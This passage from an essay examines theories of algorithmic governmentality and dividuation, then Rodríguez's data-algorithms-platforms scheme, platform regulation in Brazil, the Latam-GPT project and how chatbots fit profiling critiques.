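This argument moves too quickly from effects on the model to effects on people, because an error that doesn't disrupt a model may still disrupt somebody's life. Rantala and Muilu mention a man in Finland who applied online for credit to buy building materials. The lender's system rejected him based on a combination of categories that included his gender, where he lived and the language he spoke. The rejection need not have disrupted the system, but the case led to a legal ruling on discrimination. The profile therefore gave rise to the kind of challenge that Rouvroy and Berns say is becoming rare.

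### Dividuation

Rodríguez wrote a 2018 article on the concept, "Gubernamentalidad algorítmica". Manzullo, in *Poder e institución de lo social*, cites the article among the Foucauldian works on this form of power, but draws an objection to Rouvroy and Berns mainly from Rodríguez's 2019 book. In the book, Rodríguez argues that people become subjects partly through the same data that Rouvroy and Berns place below the level of the person. In his account, a profile detaches from individuals, so that it both is and isn't them, and they build a self by interacting with it.

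Bruno and Rodríguez later called this process "dividuation", meaning individuation that works on dividual material. They agree with Rouvroy and Berns that algorithmic governmentality is an attempt to capture the process for profit. But they don't think the capture is complete, or that it discredits what people manage to become in the meantime.

Their two main arguments answer the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler more than they answer Rouvroy and Berns. Stiegler held that calculation subdues everything singular in people and so "disindividuates" them. Bruno and Rodríguez reply that he seems to imagine a solid modern individual for digital practices to break up, though Nietzsche and Freud had already found that individual to be divided. This may be a fair criticism of Stiegler, but Rouvroy and Berns don't assume a solid individual. They follow Simondon in treating the individual as a relation,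 and they criticise data protection law for its possessive individualism. Even if people were always divided, they may now have fewer chances to do anything about it.

The other argument comes from the philosopher Yuk Hui. Stiegler used "disindividuation" for an inability to individuate, whether alone or with others. Hui points out that for Simondon it was a neutral and necessary phase of individuation, in which an old structure dissolves and a new one replaces it. This is a useful correction to Stiegler's vocabulary, but it doesn't show that a new structure is forming now. Rouvroy and Berns's complaint was that profiling removes the mismatches from which one could form, and answering it would require a description of the new structure, not just a general theory of phases.

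Bruno and Rodríguez's better evidence comes from Celia Lury and Sophie Day, who argue that recommendation systems address each person as "a you", someone specific who is also like the other members of a class that keeps changing. This challenges Rouvroy and Berns's claim that profiling never calls on the subject. A list headed "recommended for you" does call on someone, and at least some people must wonder whether they are really the sort of person who would like what is on it. Lury and Day also warn that personalisation limits who people can be, so their work supports the claim that subjectivation continues but suggests that it is not especially free.

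Self-tracking is harder to classify. For Bruno and Rodríguez, people who change their habits after reading their own health data are an example of dividuation. Rouvroy and Berns think, as they say in a footnote, that the practice refines an existing subject instead of producing one. That distinction is weak, since the ancient exercises that Foucault studied also refined people who already existed. Their stronger point is that self-trackers have taken the technology back for private use, whereas most people have no relation with their statistical double. Still, someone who wears a fitness watch can see their step count but probably can't see the profile that a company makes from it.

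Gendler (2018), in *Gubernamentalidad algorítmica, redes sociales y neutralidad de la red*, had already tried to join the two sides. Gendler combines Rouvroy and Berns's concept with Simondon's theory and Rodríguez's idea of "informational normalisation", and treats social network profiles as modulators. On this view, people continue to individuate, but profiles help steer the process. This seems a sensible middle position, and it shifts the disagreement to how much profiles steer individuation.

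### How much room does modulation leave?

Simondon dealt with modulation in a 1962 text on amplification. Rantala and Muilu complain that writers who connect Simondon with the dividual, including Bruno and Rodríguez, mostly leave it out. (They find no clear evidence that Deleuze had read it either.)

The text distinguishes transduction from modulation. In transduction, a change spreads from one region to the next and restructures each, as a forest fire does. Modulation controls transduction so that it works under regular conditions. Very little energy is needed to direct a much larger process, and anything new takes its form from the existing structure. Simondon called modulation the model of how authority exercises control in society.

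This weakens Bruno and Rodríguez's use of Hui. If a new structure depends on transduction, and modulation makes transduction less likely, an old structure could dissolve and leave people with endless variations on what the system already recognises. The text that Bruno and Rodríguez pass over therefore supports Rouvroy and Berns's argument.

Rantala and Muilu call such control "fierce and even total" in their abstract, but they conclude that it is never total, because it only ever grasps parts of a person, although total control is becoming a more pressing threat. The conclusion fits their argument better. Their main example is blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep up to date, in principle without a central authority. Some blockchains can run "smart contracts", which are agreements written as programs. They argue that if an institution ran on such a system, nobody could decide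 whether to follow a rule, because the system would execute the code.

That would be a severe form of control, but it is an odd example of modulation. The rules of a blockchain are set in advance, like Deleuze's mould, whereas the norms that Rouvroy and Berns describe keep changing with behaviour. Rantala and Muilu also show that people remain in charge of much of it. Users can vote on changes to the rules, and according to a 2021 review that Rantala and Muilu cite, four groups of operators held over 53 percent of the computing power that validates Bitcoin transactions. They also suggest that a blockchain could support transindividual relations if its code were open and users could take part in technical updates.

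Hernández Martínez (2025), in *Del individuo al dividuo (Deleuze) y al sujeto larval (Agamben)*, finds a more everyday form of closure on Facebook. The paper starts from a scene described by the French philosopher Louis Althusser, in which a policeman calls out in the street and a passer-by turns round, recognising themselves as the person he means. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben thought that newer devices no longer produce a subject in this strong sense. A mobile phone gives its owner a number and television gives the viewer a place in the ratings, leaving only a "larval" subject.

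Hernández Martínez argues that even on Facebook, where users work hard at showing who they are, the making and the unmaking of a subject have become almost impossible to tell apart. The confessions that build up a user's personality also supply the company with data, and users then try to live up to the idealised image they have posted. Hernández Martínez concludes, with Agamben, that no "real" subjectivation takes place.

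It is unclear what would count as real here. In Foucault's account, people always became subjects partly by submitting to something, so a company's profit from the process can't by itself make the result unreal. Hernández Martínez also concludes that Facebook is disputed territory because subjectivity is a battlefield. Bruno and Rodríguez reach a similar conclusion, but neither article describes an actual fight.

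### Students and their phones

There is a little evidence about how users respond. In the first half of 2022, communication students at the National University of Cuyo (UNCuyo) in Argentina studied their own use of digital media for the final assignment of a seminar on computing and society. They used autoethnography, in which people study a culture through their own lives. Exercises encouraged them to step back from individual and shared habits they took for granted, and to consider what they might change together.

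After the exercises, students saw their phone use as less natural, though not completely, and they felt tension and mixed feelings about the changes they explored. Foucault's "technologies of the self" helped explain this, but only up to a point. A course assignment can't show what students do when nobody is grading them, and communication students may be unusually willing to question their phone use. Still, the result counts against any claim that profiling ends reflection. It also fits the word "rarefied" rather well, since the students needed a university to give them an occasion to reflect.

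Manzullo's more general argument helps to explain this. He argues that algorithmic governmentality exists alongside states, laws and disciplinary institutions rather than replacing them, and that the old and new powers sometimes compete and sometimes cooperate. Rouvroy and Berns concentrate on the new power, so they say little about the occasions the older ones still give people to become subjects. Examples are the discrimination law that the Finnish applicant could appeal to and the students' seminar.

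Manzullo is less fair in accusing Rouvroy and Berns of complete confidence in the objectivity of data, since they repeatedly describe that objectivity as apparent. A better objection is that a system that prevents people from giving their own account of themselves must still make them subjects in some way. Manzullo also worries that platforms with this much influence over people have none of the formal responsibility of governments.

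The law can supply some of that responsibility, but Rouvroy and Berns had already noticed a gap. When they wrote, a European directive protected people against significant decisions based solely on automated processing. But the directive covered only data about identifiable people, and profiling can work on anonymous data.

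## Data, algorithms and platforms: how the theory becomes a political proposal

In *Capitalismo y más allá. De la IA al esquema DAP*, Rodríguez (2025) looks beyond data protection to the whole system that gathers data and puts them to use. "DAP" stands for data, algorithms and platforms, which in his account produce and reinforce one another. His CONICET profile lists the same three terms as his research topic.

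Rodríguez had been discussing data, algorithms and platforms together in interviews for some years. In a July 2020 interview with Lorca (2020) for the Buenos Aires newspaper *Página/12*, he wondered whether they amounted to a new "primitive accumulation", Marx's term for the seizures of land and wealth that started capitalism. He said people were constantly producing data for sale through activities that didn't feel like work and earned them no wage. He didn't know whether to call the result surplus value, and said he had no settled view.

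### What "platform capitalism" leaves out

The writer Nick Srnicek uses "platform capitalism" to describe an economy in which firms profit by owning the place where other people meet and trade. Rodríguez accepts much of this account, including its explanation of monopoly. A service becomes more useful as more people join it, so business gradually moves to Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft.

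Rodríguez thinks the economists' account fails to explain why people take part so eagerly. In May 2025 he told a panel, published as *Sociedad y tecnologías digitales* (Peirone, Rodríguez, Urresti et al., 2025), that platform capitalism wouldn't exist without people's attachment to a kind of "communicational fanaticism". He also doubted that anyone could say whether the economy or people changed first. The economists can partly explain participation, since someone may join WhatsApp simply because their family uses it, but this doesn't explain why the same person posts a photo of every meal.

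Rodríguez therefore combines three accounts of what data and algorithms produce. Matteo Pasquinelli and Vladan Joler compare machine learning to an optical instrument, with data as the object observed, algorithms as the means of observing, and a statistical model of the patterns as the product. José van Dijck, Thomas Poell and Martijn de Waal, in *The Platform Society* (2018), study platforms, including the interfaces where users interact with one another and the company, and the ownership and terms of use behind them. Rouvroy and Berns describe the third product, the profile.

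Rodríguez credits Rouvroy and Berns with the idea that a profile acts back on people, who identify with it and may become subjects through it. This sounds more like his own position than theirs, and merging the two obscures a disagreement that he and Bruno had set out openly four years earlier.

### The loop, seen from a music service

Rodríguez told Lorca that people who once swapped cassettes in Buenos Aires's Parque Rivadavia now have Spotify. Spotify is a convenient example of how the three parts of the scheme work together.

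Rodríguez prefers the Latin *captum*, something taken, to *datum*, something given, because something becomes data only when someone decides to record it. A listener's choice to skip a song after twenty seconds is now recorded, whereas nobody in the park wrote down which tapes people put back. He follows Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejías in using "datafication" to mean both turning life into data and getting value from that data.

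A machine-learning system then compares the skip with other people's and picks the next song. If the listener skips again, the model has to change. Rodríguez calls this stage "algorithmisation" and concedes that it's hard to separate from the previous one, because the algorithm's choice of song produces the next piece of data.

"Platformisation" is the wider process by which activities come to depend on such services. Musicians and listeners draw each other to a service, and both leave more data there. Some musicians may move the chorus forward to prevent skips, in which case the pattern has changed the music it came from. Van Dijck pictures this system as a tree. The roots are infrastructure such as Amazon's cloud, the trunk is the intermediaries nearly everyone passes through, and the branches are services for one sector, such as Uber. Spotify would be a branch, and it reaches many of its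 listeners through Apple's and Google's app stores. Van Dijck thinks companies in the trunk have the most power because they can shape everything above and below them.

Rodríguez dates the growth of platforms by three events. After the dot-com crash of 2000, investors moved their money into new platforms. The pandemic of 2020 sent most social traffic through the five big companies, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off a race to control AI. He told the 2025 panel that when he went out for food early in the pandemic, the only sound he heard was the bicycles of delivery riders, and he thought of it as the sound of a society.

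### A problem at each stage

Rodríguez says that companies mostly extract data without users' agreement. He also cites van Dijck's observation that people have come to accept giving up data about their communications in exchange for a service, and that few seem willing to pay for more privacy. These claims seem to conflict, since accepting an exchange is a way of agreeing to it. Both can be true if people accept the exchange without knowing what they are giving up, which is probably what usually happens. For example, a listener may know that Spotify keeps a record of the songs they play without knowing what else a company could infer from it.

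States also collect data. In December 2025 Rodríguez told Pirrotta, Lerman and Batyk (2025), in *Se naturalizó que los Estados y las corporaciones recopilen datos*, that people had come to see this as natural in three steps: the attacks of 11 September 2001, the pandemic, and the acceleration of AI, which he dated to 2023. He said that university teachers open Google Meet without wondering what else they could use. He also called WhatsApp largely a spy program that gathers data from everything else open on a device, which exaggerates what one app can normally access on a phone. He made this remark in a WhatsApp voice message, so his own use of the app supports his point about habit.

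Algorithms are a problem partly because users can't see how they work, and partly because they carry biases from both people and machines. Rodríguez worries more about offices that treat a correlation as a cause. A person's purchases, daily route and favourite series may be correlated without any of them causing the others. When a music service makes this mistake, the listener hears a song they dislike, but similar systems help decide on loans, welfare payments and health policy.

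The argument needs a distinction between predicting an outcome and changing it, which he doesn't draw. A lender can predict missed payments from a correlation alone, and the applicant's complaint is then about fairness, as in the Finnish case. A health ministry that wants fewer missed appointments needs to know what causes them. If people who move house frequently also tend to miss medical appointments, the ministry has to know whether moving is the reason before it spends money on reminders or on housing.

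Platforms raise both problems and also a problem of ownership. Rodríguez considers them as public as a ministry, yet their owners run them for profit, treat data and algorithms as private property and keep the results from public scrutiny. The owners also write much of the law that governs platforms, through licences and terms of service. The comparison with a ministry is strongest for a messaging service that schools and clinics depend on, and weaker for Spotify, whose listeners can switch to another service.

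In his 2021 conversation with Osorio and Polo, Rodríguez insisted that the technology does not require this arrangement, in which data is something to extract and platforms turn every event into money. He traced it to the 1990s, when governments deregulated telecommunications and left companies such as Google, and later Uber, a market with few rules.

### Regulation, resistance and alternatives

The 2025 article outlines three political routes, and its example of regulation is Brazil. On 30 August 2024, a judge of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court suspended X, formerly Twitter, after it disobeyed orders to block accounts that spread hate and false news. The site came back in October, once the company had complied and paid its fines. For Rodríguez, the case suggests how states can use powers they already have to confront platforms. But as he notes, it concerned the moderation of posts, so it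 did not address X's algorithms or its use of data.

Brazil has since changed its rules for platforms. In June 2025 the same court decided that platforms can be liable for some illegal posts even when no judge has ordered their removal. The Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, enacted in September 2025, forbids companies from profiling minors to target them with advertising. This law fits Rodríguez's argument better than the suspension of X does, because it restricts profiling.

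Rodríguez's view of privacy law has shifted. In 2021 he told Osorio and Polo that fighting for privacy was a fine option but a "very liberal" one, since the idea of privacy was in crisis. On the May 2025 panel he supported regulation but warned that a state might protect something nobody wanted protected. That December he told Pirrotta and colleagues that children's rights needed restoring more than rethinking, and that privacy was tied to safety, integrity and identity. The December position is the most convincing of the three, because a teenager who happily shows her bedroom to strangers hasn't agreed to let an insurer score her.

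He has been more tentative about resistance. He told Lorca in 2020 that nobody quite knew where it would come from. He expected many local, short-lived protests that would be hard to unite, but he refused to assume that loose organisation meant political weakness. The 2025 article mentions unions of platform workers and methods of escaping data surveillance. These are very different, because delivery riders know whose app sets their pay, whereas people who dislike being profiled have no obvious opponent. Rodríguez himself told the panel that there can be no resistance until some organisation identifies what to resist.

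Fernando Peirone, who also spoke on the panel, had some evidence of the second kind. He and Urresti had studied children around the end of primary school in greater Buenos Aires and found that some look for ways to train or confuse the algorithms. Peirone called such practices political. Platforms can also easily absorb them, as Rouvroy and Berns's point about errors suggests.

The third route is to build alternatives. Rodríguez points out that machine learning is only one family of algorithms, and that others need neither profiles nor large amounts of data, which leaves them open to inspection. For instance, a welfare office could use a program that applies published rules, and a claimant could check each step. He also mentions platform cooperatives, an idea he takes from Trebor Scholz, in which the people who use or work through a service own it. He says very little about how they would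 compete, although the network effects he describes elsewhere work against new ones. A new delivery cooperative, for example, needs customers to attract restaurants but can't attract customers without restaurants.

Alternatives also require people who can build and judge them. Rodríguez takes from Simondon the idea of a technical culture, in which people understand machines well enough to change them, and in December 2025 he told Pirrotta and colleagues that citizens should learn to program. An experiment in his own teaching suggests that this won't be enough. He told the panel about an exam in which students put the question to ChatGPT and then had to criticise its answer. The students couldn't apply concepts from the course, such as confirmation bias, and he blamed a lack of critical attitude, which programming lessons may not teach.

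### Latin America and its own language model

Rodríguez argues, building on 2019 work with Darío Sandrone, that Latin America faces these choices from a weak position. The United States and China have allied themselves with large platform companies. The European Union has few such companies but a tradition of regulation, though he finds its efforts not very effective. Latin America has neither, and it supplies lithium and water to the industry much as it once supplied other raw materials. He also argues that data extraction is more intense there because the region has little power to object. He offers no measurements for this, and a phone in Bogotá may yield no more data than one in Chicago, although the region clearly lacks a say in the terms of extraction.

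In their introduction to a set of articles on the subject, Rivoir and Castillo (2026) describe the same weakness, writing that the region adopts AI readily but has limited means of influencing the infrastructure behind it. In October 2026, the UN's economic commission for the region (CEPAL) and Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) presented a regional index that includes figures on this infrastructure. According to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), Brazil has around nine-tenths of the region's AI chip capacity, and Germany has 29 times as much as Brazil. The presenters urged countries to pool their efforts to avoid depending on the technology giants.

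CENIA also leads Latam-GPT, the language model that Rodríguez cites as an example of regional governments and institutions creating their own technology. The model has since launched, and Giandana Gigena (2026) used the occasion to ask, in *La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano*, what the region should prioritize. Linna (2026), in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*, presents it as a way to counter linguistic bias and cultural gaps in other models. About 60 institutions from 15 countries have taken part, and its training data contains more than 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words, in Spanish and Portuguese.

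The model runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports that Microsoft and CENIA have signed a two-year memorandum. It begins with US$250,000 in computing credits, which are to last until February 2027. The memorandum doesn't specify the terms on which others may use, change or redistribute the model. In van Dijck's picture, Latin America's alternative is therefore a branch that draws on the roots of one of the five big companies. The report appeared ten days after CENIA helped present the index and its warning about dependence.

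Rodríguez's old remark about a state-owned Google applies here as well. Latam-GPT keeps the architecture of other large language models, a neural network too complicated for its users to inspect, but changes whose words it is trained on. This helps a school or ministry that can adapt the model instead of training its own, if the licence allows it, but it isn't the different kind of algorithm that Rodríguez hopes for in the same article. The project's promoters also think companies have taken too little data from the region, since they say Spanish makes up about 4 percent of the data used to train large models and Portuguese about 2 percent. This can be true even if companies take too much data about people's behaviour, because the promoters are concerned with books, laws and ways of speaking.

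### Does the scheme fit generative AI?

Language models fit awkwardly into a scheme that grew out of profiling, because they learn to predict text and can answer a question without a profile of the person who asked. Rodríguez treats ChatGPT mainly as a catalyst that pushed large companies to seek dominant positions in AI. He also adopts Mariano Zukerfeld and Guillermina Yansen's definition of platforms, which excludes any application whose users deal only with the software and its owner's product. A simple chatbot isn't a platform by that definition, although Rodríguez counts the release of ChatGPT among the three decisive moments of platformisation.

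The article's opening example has the same difficulty. Rodríguez says Google indirectly won the 2024 Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry. That stretches the facts, since Geoffrey Hinton did his prizewinning work decades before joining Google, and two other laureates, John Hopfield and David Baker, worked at universities. AlphaFold, the Google system recognized by the prizes, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. It uses data and algorithms and produces a model, but it doesn't profile anyone.

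The scheme holds up better if we treat the profile as one possible product among the three that Rodríguez collected. A chatbot still has a model and an interface, and its makers still face questions about whose text they took and who owns the result. A company builds a profile again when it stores conversations and uses them to tailor answers or advertising. In December 2025 Rodríguez described AI to Pirrotta and colleagues as a much faster calculation of cultural patterns that people already followed. He had recommendation systems in mind, but the description fits a model trained on human writing at least as well.

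Some of his other public remarks are less careful. He told the May 2025 panel that OpenAI stopped being open when Bill Gates bought it, but Microsoft invested in OpenAI without buying it, and Gates no longer ran Microsoft. He also predicted that the belief that AI changes everything would pass, as the excitement over Dolly the cloned sheep had. He said that no cloned higher mammals were around today, although Argentine breeders clone polo ponies as a business. But he also warned the panel that the worst thing social scientists could do was to say that nothing was happening.

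Rodríguez came closest to describing what is new about chatbots when he discussed ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist by picking out a word and turning it into a question. If someone typed "my mother", it might ask what the problem with her was. He told the panel that, according to ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, people who had tried the program wanted to keep talking to it instead of to a psychologist. Rodríguez saw the same behavior in how people now ask ChatGPT about everything, although the two programs work quite differently. Chatbot users may explain their feelings at length and in confidence, while Spotify has to guess a listener's feelings from a skipped song. A regulator who thinks only about clicks and correlations would miss how a chatbot company could use what people tell it.
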